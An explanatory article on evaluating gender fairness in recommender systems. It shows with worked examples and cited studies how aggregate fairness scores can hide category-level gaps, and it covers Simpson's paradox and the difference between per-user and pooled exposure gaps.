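# Why average fairness scores can hide category-level disparities in recommendations, and how to evaluate each category

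## Recommenders, user groups, item categories and fairness scores

A recommender system is software that picks from a large catalogue the few items a person is most likely to want, such as films on a streaming service, restaurants on a review site or vacancies on a job board. These systems do not work equally well for everyone, so researchers compare how well they serve different *user groups*, meaning people who share an attribute such as gender or age. They usually condense the comparison into a single fairness score. An *item category* is a class of items within the catalogue, such as a film genre or a type of work. An *aggregate score* is a fairness score that covers all the categories together, without distinguishing between them.

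### From past interactions to a ranked list

A recommender starts from a record of what people did. Some of that record is explicit, such as a rating of four stars out of five. The rest is implicit, such as a click or a purchase, from which the system infers that the person liked the item. The recommender then predicts a relevance score for each item, sorts the items by that score, and shows the user the top of the list, usually leaving out items the user has already seen (Rampisela, 2025, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*). A list of K recommended items is called a *top-K list*. K is typically between 1 and 20 because screen space is limited.

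Many recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, the idea that people with similar histories will like similar things. A neighbourhood model, for example, can find the users who most resemble a given person and average their ratings. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short vector of numbers and predicts a rating from the product of the two. Neither method needs gender data. But gender and viewing habits are correlated, and Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025) point out in *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness* that a model can pick up gender from viewing habits.

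To judge a list, an evaluator has to know what the user wanted, but can't ask the users in an old dataset. The standard workaround is to hide part of each user's history from the model and test whether the model can predict it. Kheya and colleagues use 70% of the interactions to train the model, 10% to tune and check it during training, and 20% to test it. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, instead order each user's interactions by time, treat the first 80% as history and test on the rest. Either way, an item in the hidden part counts as *relevant* to that user, and every other item as irrelevant.

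That last convention is a weak point because it counts a good recommendation as a mistake when the user would have loved the film but never came across it. Rampisela notes that low scores therefore do not necessarily mean a poor recommender. The problem is worse for comparisons between groups if one group's records are less complete than the other's. Splitting the data without regard to time adds another problem, because the model may then learn from interactions that happened after the ones it has to predict.

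### Scoring one list

Suppose a user has three films in the hidden part of her history. The recommender shows her five films, and the first and fourth are among those three.

*Precision* is the share of the list that is relevant, here 2/5 or 0.4. *Recall* is the share of the relevant items that appear in the list, here 2/3 or 0.67. The *hit ratio* is cruder. In its common form, each user counts as 1 if their list contains at least one relevant item, as this user's does, and 0 otherwise, and the hit ratio is the average over users.

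None of these measures changes if the five films are reordered, although users are much more likely to notice a film at the top of a list. *Normalized discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, accounts for order. A relevant item in position j gets 1/log₂(j + 1) points, so relevant items further down the list get fewer points.

| Position | Relevant? | Weight, 1/log₂(j + 1) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
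| 1 | yes | 1.000 | 33.9% |
| 2 | no | 0.631 | 21.4% |
| 3 | no | 0.500 | 17.0% |
| 4 | yes | 0.431 | 14.6% |
| 5 | no | 0.387 | 13.1% |

The list scores 1.000 + 0.431 = 1.431 points. The best possible list would put all three relevant films in the first three positions and score 1.000 + 0.631 + 0.500 = 2.131. NDCG is 1.431 divided by 2.131, or 0.67. If the two relevant films had come fourth and fifth, precision would still be 0.4, but NDCG would fall to 0.38.

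The last column of the table gives each film's *exposure*, which is the attention that evaluators assume it receives given its position in the list, without tracking what the user looked at. Taturyan and colleagues use exposure to measure the quality of a list. They add up the exposure of the relevant items (33.9% + 14.6% = 48.5%) and divide it by the most that any ranking could have given them (72.3%). They call the result *utility*. Here it is 0.67, the same as NDCG, because the two are equivalent with these weights and yes-or-no relevance. Without the division, users with only a few relevant items would score low however good their lists were.

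### Fairness to users and fairness to items

Exposure also matters to the people behind the items, because it affects what musicians earn from their songs and sellers from their products. Researchers therefore separate *user-side* fairness, which concerns how well the system serves the people who receive recommendations, from *item-side* fairness, which concerns how it shares out exposure among items and their providers. Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues call these consumer fairness and provider fairness in *A Flexible Framework for Evaluating User and Item Fairness in Recommender Systems*, and use a third label for work that addresses both.

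The two sides can conflict. A film service that promotes niche titles to a general audience gives those titles more exposure but gives many viewers worse recommendations. Whether the recommendations are fair depends largely on how much exposure each item deserves. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) uses two rules from earlier research. The first makes a category's exposure proportional to the number of items in it, so a genre with a tenth of the films gets a tenth of the exposure. The second makes exposure proportional to the category's average relevance to the user, so the service need not show much horror to someone who never watches it.

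Comparing women with men within each genre is a user-side question, even though the genres are a property of the items.

### Two meanings of equal treatment

On the user side, most definitions descend from two ideas in the study of classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into yes and no. Let S be the user's group, let Ŷ = 1 mean that the program says yes, and let Y = 1 mean that yes is the right answer. *Demographic parity* holds when both groups get a yes equally often:

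P(Ŷ = 1 | S = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = men)

*Equal opportunity* holds when they get it equally often among the people for whom yes is right:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = women, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = men, Y = 1)

In recommendation, a yes can mean that an item appears in the user's top-K list, and the right answer is yes when the user wants the item. Suppose a job board has 100 women and 100 men, and 20 of the women and 40 of the men want managerial jobs. The recommender shows these jobs only to 10 of the interested women and 20 of the interested men. Demographic parity fails because 10% of all women and 20% of all men see managerial jobs. Equal opportunity still holds because half of the interested people in each group see them.

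Researchers disagree about which of the two standards is right. In *Beyond Parity*, Yao and Huang (2017) argue that demographic parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the attribute in question. They say that tastes do differ by gender and age, and that forcing the lists to match may significantly damage the recommendations. The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) also notes that parity of recommendations ignores differences in how useful the lists are to each group.

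However, a good argument against equal opportunity is that it assumes the record of who wants what is accurate. If women on the job board rarely applied for managerial posts because an earlier system rarely showed them any, then the figure of 20 partly reflects past unfairness, and a recommender that follows it will continue the pattern. Kheya and colleagues worry about this sort of loop, in which a system learns stereotypes from old data and then narrows what people see. Their fairness score is adapted from demographic parity.

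### How evaluators make the usual score

In practice, most user-side evaluations follow the spirit of equal opportunity and compare the quality of the lists. The evaluator computes a measure such as precision, recall or NDCG for every user, averages it within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. *Recommender Systems for Sustainability* (2024), a survey, gives a version for a job recommender that turns the difference into a score out of 1:

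fairness = 1 − |accuracy(male) − accuracy(female)|

If the average is 0.30 for women and 0.32 for men, the score is 0.98. A perfect score means the two averages are equal. When the measure is utility, Taturyan and colleagues call this *utility parity*.

Reporting a separate average for each user group improves on reporting one average over all users, which gives the larger group more weight. For example, if 28% of users are women, with an average NDCG of 0.20, and 72% are men, with an average of 0.30, the overall average is 0.27, which is close to the men's average but well above the women's. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) made the case for evaluating demographic groups separately. It found differences in measured effectiveness between groups in two datasets from different domains, and these did not always follow group size. *Revisiting Popularity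 and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) repeated the analysis and found lower utility for women than for men.

Not everyone agrees that the two averages should be equal. Deldjoo and colleagues give the example of a service with free and paying members, where it may be fair to give paying members better recommendations. Their method lets the designer choose a target distribution and then measures how far the system departs from it. For gender, though, the usual target is equality, which is also the target implied by subtracting one average from the other.

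### The MovieLens and Yelp data

Such experiments need a dataset that records both users' gender and items' categories, and few public datasets do. The most common choice is ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. GroupLens has published several sets of these ratings, but only two of them, 100K and 1M, include gender and age, according to *MovieLens Data* in the documentation for LensKit, a software toolkit for recommender research.

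The smaller set holds 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. GroupLens' *ml 100k README* dates them from September 1997 to April 1998. The larger set holds 1,000,209 ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 users who joined the site in 2000. Every user in both sets rated at least 20 films. A film can belong to several genres. The larger set records gender as M or F, and GroupLens warns that users supplied it voluntarily and nobody checked it.

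Yelp, a site where people review local businesses, does not include users' gender in the data it publishes. In *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, Mansoury, Burke and colleagues (2019) used an online tool to guess gender from users' names, which allowed them to favour the more reliable guesses. Any remaining wrong guesses would mix the two groups and tend to make a gap between them look smaller. The researchers also kept only users and businesses with at least 40 ratings each, which left 1,355 users and 1,272 businesses. The results therefore describe heavy users of the site and may not hold for people who review only occasionally.

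Researchers usually trim the data further before an experiment. These are the sizes that Kheya and colleagues report for their versions:

| Dataset | Categories | Interactions | Users | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 18 | 99,287 | 943 | 1,349 |
| MovieLens-1M | 18 | 999,611 | 6,040 | 3,416 |
| Yelp | 21 | 97,991 | 1,316 | 1,272 |

Taturyan and colleagues cut MovieLens-1M down much more. They keep only films that belong to exactly one of six genres, which leaves 1,280 films and 5,018 users, 28% of them women. In the hidden part of the histories, romance accounts for 40% of the films relevant to women and 28% of those relevant to men, while science fiction accounts for 14% and 19%. So, on average, a woman's NDCG in this dataset depends more than a man's on how well the recommender handles romance, and less on how well it handles science fiction.

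Each user's results for romances, crime films and horror films are combined into one number before the evaluator subtracts one group's average from the other's. The two averages could therefore be equal even though the recommender serves women badly on one genre and men badly on another.

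## How a single score can look fair when categories are not

A *category gap* is the difference between two user groups on a measure computed within one category. An aggregate score can hide this gap in three ways. Gaps that favour women in some categories can cancel gaps that favour men in others. A large gap in a small category can barely change the average. And some measures count successful recommendations regardless of the item's category.

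### Cancellation

The user whose list of five films had relevant ones in first and fourth place had a utility of 0.67. If the first was a romance and the fourth a horror film, the romance contributed 1.000/2.131, or 0.47, and the horror film 0.431/2.131, or 0.20. These contributions add up to her utility because they have the same denominator, called the *normaliser*, which is the best score that any ranking could have given her.

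Taturyan and colleagues split utility by category in exactly this way and then average each part over the women and over the men. The averages add up too. Suppose a job platform produces these figures:

| | Managerial | Administrative | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gap (women − men) | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

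Women get a third as much utility from managerial jobs as men do, and men get a third as much from administrative jobs as women do. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would still report perfect parity.

The general rule is short. Write W₁, W₂ and so on for women's average utility in each category, M₁, M₂ and so on for men's, and g₁, g₂ and so on for the gaps. Then

aggregate gap = (W₁ + W₂ + …) − (M₁ + M₂ + …) = g₁ + g₂ + …

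If every category gap is zero, the right-hand side sums to zero, so the aggregate gap is also zero. Equal utility in every category, which Taturyan and colleagues call *conditional utility parity*, therefore guarantees equal utility overall. The converse is false, since the table's aggregate gap is zero although two of its three category gaps are not. Overall parity only requires the gaps to sum to zero, and with three categories, any two gaps can be offset by a third.

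Category gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the aggregate gap equals the sum of the absolute category gaps only when they all point the same way. Otherwise it is smaller. In the table, the absolute gaps sum to 0.40, but the aggregate gap is 0. An aggregate gap of 0.12 across three categories means at least one category has a gap of 0.04 or more, but a small aggregate gap does not rule out large gaps in individual categories.

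This arithmetic works only if every item belongs to exactly one category, because a film counted in full as both a romance and a horror film would enter the sum twice. It also requires the shared normaliser. Suppose every woman wants three romances and one science fiction film, and every man wants one romance and three science fiction films. The evaluator measures recall separately for each genre, dividing by the number of films the user wants in that genre. The recommender finds 80% of the wanted romances and 40% of the wanted science fiction for both women and men, so both category gaps are zero. But women's overall recall is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70, and men's is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50. Zero gaps in every category therefore no longer guarantee a zero gap overall, and with other numbers one group can even score higher in every category but lower overall.

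The shared normaliser also has a drawback. As Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge, a category gap may partly reflect how often each group wants that category. If the same women and men had a perfect recommender, with a recall of 1 for everybody, women's score would split into 0.75 from romance and 0.25 from science fiction, and men's would split the other way round. The gaps would be +0.50 and −0.50 even though the recommender found every film each person wanted. By the same reasoning, the job table doesn't prove that the platform serves women badly on managerial jobs, because fewer women might want them.

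### A simulated job platform

Taturyan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which gender differences in taste can't explain the disparities. They simulated a job platform with 8,000 users, about 40% of them women, and 300 offers split equally among managerial, administrative and other jobs. Each user had random tastes and a random liking for each category, and neither depended on gender. A user with neutral tastes had about a 5% chance of being interested in an offer, rising to about 18% if the user's liking for the offer's category was one standard deviation above average. Recommendations based on users' true interests would have no gender gap in any category.

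The researchers introduced bias into the record of past behaviour by deleting each woman's interest in a managerial offer, and each man's interest in an administrative offer, with probability β, using values of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.5, the record contains about half of women's managerial interests but all of men's, as might happen if an earlier system had rarely shown women those jobs.

The researchers trained the rankers on half of the users, chose between them using a quarter, and tested the result on the remaining quarter. The rankers learned from the incomplete record, but the researchers used the users' true interests for choosing and testing. Evaluators of real systems usually can't do this, because their test data come from the same record as their training data and share its errors.

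The researchers had seven ranking methods to choose from. One ordered the offers randomly. Another was an ordinary ranker trained with LambdaMART, a common algorithm that uses decision trees to learn rankings. The other five used the same algorithm but gave women's data more or less weight. None used gender as an input. A platform can also mix methods, for example by using one for 70% of requests and another for 30%, so the researchers looked for the mixture with the highest utility (NDCG over the top 20 offers) that kept the gap between women and men within a limit. One version limited only the aggregate gap, and the other limited the gap in each category. The limit was roughly the size of gap that chance alone could produce in the ordinary ranker's results. The researchers repeated every setting with three random seeds, each of which changed the data, the split of users and the rankers.

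The aggregate gap stayed close to zero at every value of β, so the limit on it had no effect and the procedure picked whichever ranker had the highest estimated utility. But as β rose, the platform served women worse on managerial jobs and men worse on administrative ones.

Limiting the gap in each category kept all the gaps close to zero but lowered utility for both women and men. This happened because a mixture's gap is the weighted average of the gaps of the methods in it. If a ranker has a managerial gap of −0.20 and random order has a gap of zero, the platform can halve the gap only by putting the offers in random order half of the time. Adding a ranker whose gap runs the other way would reduce the gap with much less loss of utility. Giving more weight to one gender's data is one way to look for such a ranker, but Taturyan and colleagues warn that this may not be enough when the problem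 is which interests the record contains. The loss of utility therefore depends on the seven methods used, and a better set might have lost less.

The researchers then fixed β at 0.5, allowed gaps five times as wide and required utility in each category to stay near a chosen fraction of the ordinary ranker's level. When the fraction was 90% or more, the procedure used only one ranker, which was the ordinary one for two of the three seeds. At lower fractions, utility fell roughly in proportion, while the largest gap shrank faster.

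They also tested the chosen mixtures on new populations of 4,000 users in which the share of women ranged from 10% to 90%. The ordinary ranker's total utility did not depend on the share of women, but its utility for managerial jobs and its utility for administrative jobs each changed by about 20%, in opposite directions. The table of job categories above shows the same pattern. With 10% women, average managerial utility is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.28. With 90% women, it falls to 0.12, while administrative utility rises from 0.12 to 0.28. The total stays at 0.60, so a company that tracked only overall quality would not notice that its managerial recommendations had become much less useful to the average user.

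However, Taturyan and colleagues deliberately made the two biases equally strong so that the aggregate gap would stay small. Their experiment shows that biases can cancel out, and that limiting the aggregate gap does not correct them when they do. It doesn't show how often real biases balance this closely. If the researchers had deleted only women's managerial interests, the aggregate gap would probably have grown with β, and the limit could then have reduced it.

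### Opposite gaps in real film ratings

There is some evidence of the same pattern in real data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation*, trained a standard matrix factorisation model on the children's films and horror films in MovieLens-1M. This left 4,403 users, 568 films and 144,420 interactions. They measured recall in the top 20 for each *cell*, meaning one user group paired with one item category, such as women and horror films. The results are averages over five runs:

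| | Women | Men | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's films | 0.5215 | 0.4669 | +0.0546 |
| Horror films | 0.4125 | 0.4814 | −0.0689 |
| Overall | 0.5070 | 0.5018 | +0.0052 |

The overall figures differ by about half a percentage point, which Wang and colleagues report as not significant. Within each genre, the gap is more than ten times as large. Differences in how many women and men like horror don't directly explain the gap, because each cell includes only users who want at least one film of that genre, and the score is divided by the number they want.

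The rows of this table don't add up as the job figures did, because each genre has its own normaliser. Men's overall recall is higher than their recall in either genre. This can happen because a man who wants both genres counts once in the overall average and once in each genre's average. If such men tend to have low recall, they pull down both genre figures more than the overall one.

Wang and colleagues chose this pair of genres as an illustration, so the contrast may be starker than usual. But they also found gaps in opposite directions in a larger version of the data with six genres. Women had higher recall on children's films and romances, by 0.064 and 0.050. Men had higher recall on adventure, crime and horror films, by 0.051, 0.041 and 0.033, and also on science fiction. These results come from one dataset of film ratings, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of recommender.

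The researchers also tested StreamDRO, a method designed to make recommendations fairer between user groups by giving extra emphasis to poorly served users during training. On the two-genre data, it reduced the overall gap from 0.0052 to 0.0035, but the horror gap hardly changed, going from 0.0689 to 0.0695. This is expected, because StreamDRO doesn't distinguish between genres. The overall gap was already small, and the method's objective didn't specifically address women who like horror.

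Wang and colleagues argue that poor service to a group in one category is part of the unfairness, even if the group gains in another category and the gaps cancel out. Their toy example makes a good case for this view. A film service recommends one film to each of 100 women and 100 men. Ninety of the women want a romance and ten want horror, while ninety of the men want horror and ten want a romance. The service recommends romances to all the women and horror to all the men. This satisfies 90% of each gender and 90% of the people who want each genre, so it looks fair to both users and items. But the ten women who want horror and the ten men who want a romance get nothing they want, and satisfying the other users doesn't compensate them.

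The reply is more convincing when the same people use both categories. A woman who gets poor recommendations for horror and excellent ones for children's films may be content with the service as a whole. But the group average would be the same if one woman got only the poor recommendations and another got only the excellent ones.

### Dilution

Cancellation needs at least two gaps that point in opposite directions. A single gap can also go unnoticed if its category is small. Suppose that a category accounts for 2% of the items that women want and 2% of those that men want. Women's recall there is 0.20 and men's is 0.50, and recall on everything else is 0.40 for both. Then:

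women's overall recall = 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.396

men's overall recall = 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.402

The gap of 0.30 in the category shrinks to 0.006 overall, so the recommender would get a fairness score of 0.994 out of 1. An evaluator could easily dismiss the overall gap, which is about as large as the difference that Wang and colleagues found was not significant in their film data.

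Small cells are common. In the six-genre version of MovieLens used by Wang and colleagues, women's interactions with adventure films make up 2.0% of the total. In LastFM-2B, a music-listening dataset, women's interactions with jazz make up 1.3% of the subset they used. These percentages understate the cells' weight in a comparison of women with men, because men supply most of the data. Women account for about 25% of the MovieLens interactions, so adventure films make up about 8% of women's activity.

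The choice of average affects how visible a drop in one category is. If every interaction counts equally and women's recall on adventure films falls by 0.30, the average over all users falls by 0.006 and women's own average falls by 0.024. Reporting women and men separately therefore shows a change four times as large, but it is still much smaller than the drop in adventure films. Most evaluations count every user equally instead of every interaction. This changes the weights but doesn't remove the effect, because a woman who watches many kinds of film still has her adventure results averaged with the others before women and men are compared.

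The more categories there are, the less a gap in one of them moves the average. The Yelp data have more than 300 business categories, which Kheya and colleagues condense into 21. If all categories were the same size, a gap of 0.30 in one category would move the average by 0.014 with 21 categories and by 0.001 with 300.

A category's share of activity is a poor guide to how much it matters to the people who want it. Someone who uses a job board only to look for managerial posts is affected by the full managerial gap, even if those posts are 2% of the site's traffic. An unfair recommender can also make a category small, since people can't click on jobs they never see. Giving small categories little weight can still reasonably be defended, because they affect fewer recommendations and figures based on few users are noisy, so a gap of 0.30 may be partly luck.

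Adding up absolute gaps stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling out, but a low total can still hide large gaps in particular categories. Kheya and colleagues use such a total, the *Gender Balance Score*, which adds up the absolute differences between women and men on a chosen measure across all categories. On MovieLens-100K, an existing fairness-aware model, SM-GBiasedMF, scored 0.0053 on one version of it, slightly better than the 0.0060 of a model that Kheya and colleagues had trained to reduce genre gaps. Yet they found that SM-GBiasedMF still had marked gaps on romance and science fiction. The total covers 18 genres, so small gaps in most of them can offset larger ones in a few.

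### Blindness

With cancellation and dilution, an evaluator who kept the data can still recover the category gaps by splitting the score. Precision loses more information. Suppose a woman's list of ten films contains eight romances and two action films, a man's contains eight action films and two romances, and each list has three hits. Precision is 0.3 for both, and the other fourteen films count equally as misses, whatever their genre. Splitting the score by genre would show the genres of the hits but not those of the misses, which make up most of what the system recommended.

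Recall and NDCG have the same limitation because they also give no credit for irrelevant items and ignore an item's category. If fairness to users means equally effective recommendations, as in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025), two groups with equal precision count as equally well off, whatever categories their lists contain.

The best-known example in this literature comes from Kheya and colleagues, who trained four recommendation algorithms on MovieLens-100K. They selected all the women in the test data, who were the smaller group, and an equal number of randomly chosen men. For each person, they generated a list of ten films and computed its precision and the shares of the list that were romance and action. They divided films with several genres equally among those genres, so a romantic action film counts as half romance and half action. They averaged the results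 by gender.

Precision was similar for women and men under all four algorithms, but the recommended films differed. Every algorithm recommended a larger share of romances to women and a larger share of action films to men, though the size of the difference varied by algorithm. The charts make the contrast between precision and genre shares look somewhat larger than it is, because the axes for the genre shares start well above zero while the precision axis starts at zero. Kheya and colleagues also give no margins of error, so it is hard to know how much of the variation between algorithms is due to chance. But the direction was the same in all four, which is enough to show that recommendations can differ systematically even when precision is similar. Whether the difference is unfair depends partly on what the women and men wanted, which the comparison does not show.

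A recommender that aims only for accuracy can make groups' recommendations differ much more than their tastes do. Suppose a service recommends one film to each user and knows only the user's gender. On a given evening, 60% of women want a romance and 40% want an action film, and men's preferences are the reverse. The service gets the most hits by recommending romances to all the women and action films to all the men. Its precision is 0.60 for both groups, but a 20-percentage-point difference in taste has become a 100-point difference in recommendations. If the service instead recommended romances to a random 60% of the women and action films to the rest, the recommendations would match women's tastes as a group, but precision for women would fall to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

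Real recommenders have far more information about their users, so the effect is normally less extreme. But the problem is familiar enough that researchers have developed *calibrated* recommendations, which keep the mix of categories in a person's list close to the mix in their history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of these methods, notes that they help avoid lists with a single theme but that designers have to balance calibration against accuracy. A fairness evaluation based on precision gives designers no reason to accept a loss of accuracy. In the example, both versions of the service would be rated perfectly fair, and the one with the more stereotyped lists would be rated more accurate.

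## When pooled and separate comparisons point in opposite directions

Evaluators who break a fairness score down by category may find gaps that the overall score hid. They may also find that a large overall gap between women and men shrinks, disappears or reverses within each category.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians use the name *Simpson's paradox* for a pattern that holds in every part of a dataset but disappears or reverses in the whole. Suppose the women on a film service want 100 films between them, and so do the men, and the recommender finds some of these films:

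| | Crime films found | Horror films found | All films found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |
| Men | 60 of 80 (75%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

In both genres, the recommender finds a larger share of the films women want than of the films men want, yet its overall share is much lower for women. This is because it performs poorly on horror for both groups, and 80% of the films women want are horror films. If men had wanted the same mix as women, their overall figure would have been 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 35% = 43%. So the difference in mix lowers women's overall figure by 24 percentage points relative to men's, and better results within each genre raise it by 5, leaving a gap of 19.

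Both gaps favour women but the total favours men, so the gaps aren't cancelling each other out. This reversal can only happen if the two groups want different mixes of categories and the recommender works better for some categories than others.

The shared normaliser that Taturyan and colleagues use prevents a reversal, but only because it includes the difference in mix in the category gaps. Here it would give crime films a score of 0.16 for women and 0.60 for men, a gap of 0.44, even though the recommender finds a larger share of the crime films women want than of those men want.

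### The Berkeley admissions data

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to 101 departments. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If men and women had been equally likely to get in, 277 more women would have been admitted, and a shortfall that large is very unlikely to be luck.

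Each department's faculty made most of the admissions decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Sixteen had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, but their combined shortfall was only 26. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64.

The shortfall arose because women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English, for example, and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. To allow for this, Bickel and colleagues multiplied the number of women applying to each department by that department's admission rate for all applicants, and added up the results. This gave an expected total of 1,433 women. The university had admitted 1,493, so the shortfall of 277 became a surplus of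 60.

The six largest departments show the same pattern:

| Department | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 82% | 825 | 62% |
| B | 25 | 68% | 560 | 63% |
| C | 593 | 34% | 325 | 37% |
| D | 375 | 35% | 417 | 33% |
| E | 393 | 24% | 191 | 28% |
| F | 341 | 7% | 373 | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 30% | 2,691 | 45% |

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a textbook extract by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), removes the effect of department choice from the comparison of men's and women's admission rates. It averages each sex's admission rates across six departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants so that both sexes have the same mix of departments. The weighted averages are 39% for men and 43% for women.

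The size of that lead depends on the weights. Nearly all of it comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Weighting departments by women's applications instead makes the averages equal, at 30% each, while weighting by men's applications gives women a lead of about 7 points. Women's weights are the right ones for estimating how the women who applied would have fared if their departments had admitted them at the men's rates. They would have fared about the same on average, because department A's large gap in women's favour offset the slightly lower rates for women in departments C and E.

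A breakdown by category can therefore show that a system lacks a bias that the pooled score seemed to show. If a recommender has lower recall for women than for men, the evaluator should check whether it is worse for women within categories or worse at the categories women want more often. Women get worse service in both cases, but the two problems need different fixes.

### Comparing items within each list or across all lists

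The same problem arises when evaluating whether a recommender is fair to groups of items. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) considers a system that ranks posts by two groups of creators. It compares exposure only for relevant items, so not showing a post to someone who doesn't want it doesn't count as unfair. Earlier researchers had made this comparison in two ways, and the choice between them matters more than it may seem.

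An evaluator can compare two groups' exposure within each user's list or across all users at once. To get the *per-user gap*, the evaluator takes the average exposure of one group's relevant items in each list, subtracts the other group's average, and then averages these differences over users. To get the *pooled gap*, the evaluator pools every pairing of a user with an item relevant to that user, and then compares the two groups' average exposure across the pool. Prost and colleagues call this the aggregate gap, but "pooled gap" avoids confusion with a gap pooled over categories.

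Their example has a frequent user and a casual user, and two groups of items, Blue and Orange. For simplicity it uses an item's position in the list as its exposure, so a larger number is worse. The positions below, in lists of eight items, are one arrangement that produces the averages they give:

| | Relevant Blue items | Relevant Orange items | Gap (Orange − Blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 1 | 2 and 3 | +1.5 |
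| Casual user | 6 and 7 | 8 | +1.5 |
| Pooled average | 4.7 | 4.3 | −0.3 |

Orange items rank below Blue ones in both lists, by an average of 1.5 places, but they rank higher when the lists are pooled. The recommender has little information about the casual user and places everything that user wants near the bottom. Two of the three relevant Blue items belong to that user, which pulls down Blue's pooled average. The users correspond to Berkeley's departments, and most of the relevant Blue items are in the list where high ranks are hard to get.

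### What makes up the pooled gap

Prost and colleagues prove that the pooled gap always splits into two parts. For each user, let B and O be the numbers of relevant Blue and Orange items, and let N be the share of all items that are *not* relevant. Let *performance* be the average exposure of the relevant items minus that of the irrelevant ones. Then

pooled gap = sum over users of [Z × (B × O)/(B + O) × per-user gap + (O/ΣO − B/ΣB) × N × performance]

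where ΣB and ΣO are the totals over all users, and Z = 1/ΣB + 1/ΣO.

The first part measures the unequal treatment within lists. It gives most weight to users who want many items from both groups, because the groups compete directly in those users' lists. In the example, Z is 2/3 and each user contributes 2/3 × 2/3 × 1.5 = 0.67, for a total of 1.33.

The second part reflects which users want which items. The frequent user's relevant items have an average position of 2 and the other five items average 6, so performance is 2 − 6 = −4, which is good because lower positions are better. That user wants two-thirds of the relevant Orange items and one-third of the relevant Blue ones, so the contribution is (2/3 − 1/3) × 5/8 × (−4) = −0.83. The casual user's relevant items average 7 and the others average 3, so performance is 7 − 3 = +4 and the contribution is (1/3 − 2/3) × 5/8 × 4 = −0.83. The second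 part totals −1.67, which outweighs the 1.33 from the first part and leaves −0.33.

The proof uses N × performance, which is the average position of a user's relevant items minus the average position of all items. For the frequent user, that is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. An Orange item's expected position therefore has three parts: the average position in any list, how well the system serves that user, and an adjustment for how it treats Orange relative to Blue. Averaging over the users who want Orange items, doing the same for Blue, and subtracting gives the formula. The first part cancels because it is the same for every user.

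Even a flawless recommender can have a pooled gap, because of what Prost and colleagues call *competition*. Suppose one user wants two Orange items and gets them in positions 1 and 2, while another wants a single Blue item and gets it in position 1. Neither list could be better, but the average position is 1.5 for Orange and 1 for Blue, because only one of the two Orange items can be in position 1. Performance is −4 for both users, and the difference comes entirely from N, which is 6/8 for the first user and 7/8 for the second.

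The normaliser in measures such as NDCG and utility largely removes the effect of competition, but not the effect of serving some users worse than others.

### Estimating the per-user gap from sparse feedback

The per-user gap is often hard to compute directly because the evaluator needs to know several items that the same user wanted on the same occasion. Data from a live service often identify only one, because people click on a single item and leave. The most reliable feedback comes from experiments that move a randomly chosen item up the list and record how the user responds, but these also identify at most one relevant item per request. One item per request is enough to compute the pooled gap but not to make comparisons within lists.

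Prost and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting the data so that the relevant Orange and Blue items come from the same distribution of users. Differences between users then affect both averages equally, and the gap between the averages is the average per-user gap. The evaluator chooses user characteristics, such as activity or country, and calculates what share of each group's relevant items comes from each kind of user. The evaluator then weights each observation by one divided by the share for its group and kind of user.

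In the example, two-thirds of the relevant Orange items come from the frequent user, so each gets a weight of 1.5, and the one from the casual user gets a weight of 3. For Blue, the one item from the frequent user gets a weight of 3, and the two from the casual user get 1.5 each. The weighted average position is (1.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 3 + 3 × 8)/6 = 5.25 for Orange and 3.75 for Blue, which gives the correct per-user gap of 1.5. The calculation doesn't require comparing items within a list, so the six observations could have come from six different people, as long as the evaluator knew which of them were frequent users. The weights give both categories the same mix of frequent and casual users, just as one could give women and men the same mix of departments.

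When there are many characteristics, most combinations have too few observations to calculate the weights by counting, so Prost and colleagues train a model to predict how likely an item from each group is to be relevant to a given kind of user, and derive the weights from its predictions. The method can't help where one group's items are never relevant to some kind of user, because there are no relevant items from that group to give extra weight to.

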